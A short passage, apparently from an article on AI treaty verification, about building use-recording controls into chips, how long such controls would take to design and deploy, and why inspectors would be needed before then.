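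Verification would be less intrusive if chips recorded their own use. Ansari examined 20 ways to build such controls into hardware and found that those a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites estimates that designing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. Epoch AI's researchers don't expect China to have the chipmaking machines it needs to catch up with Nvidia's suppliers until after 2030, so a ban on selling chips to China could be losing force by the time chips became easy to monitor. Governments that wanted to use the ban as an inducement to join would therefore have to rely on inspectors at first.
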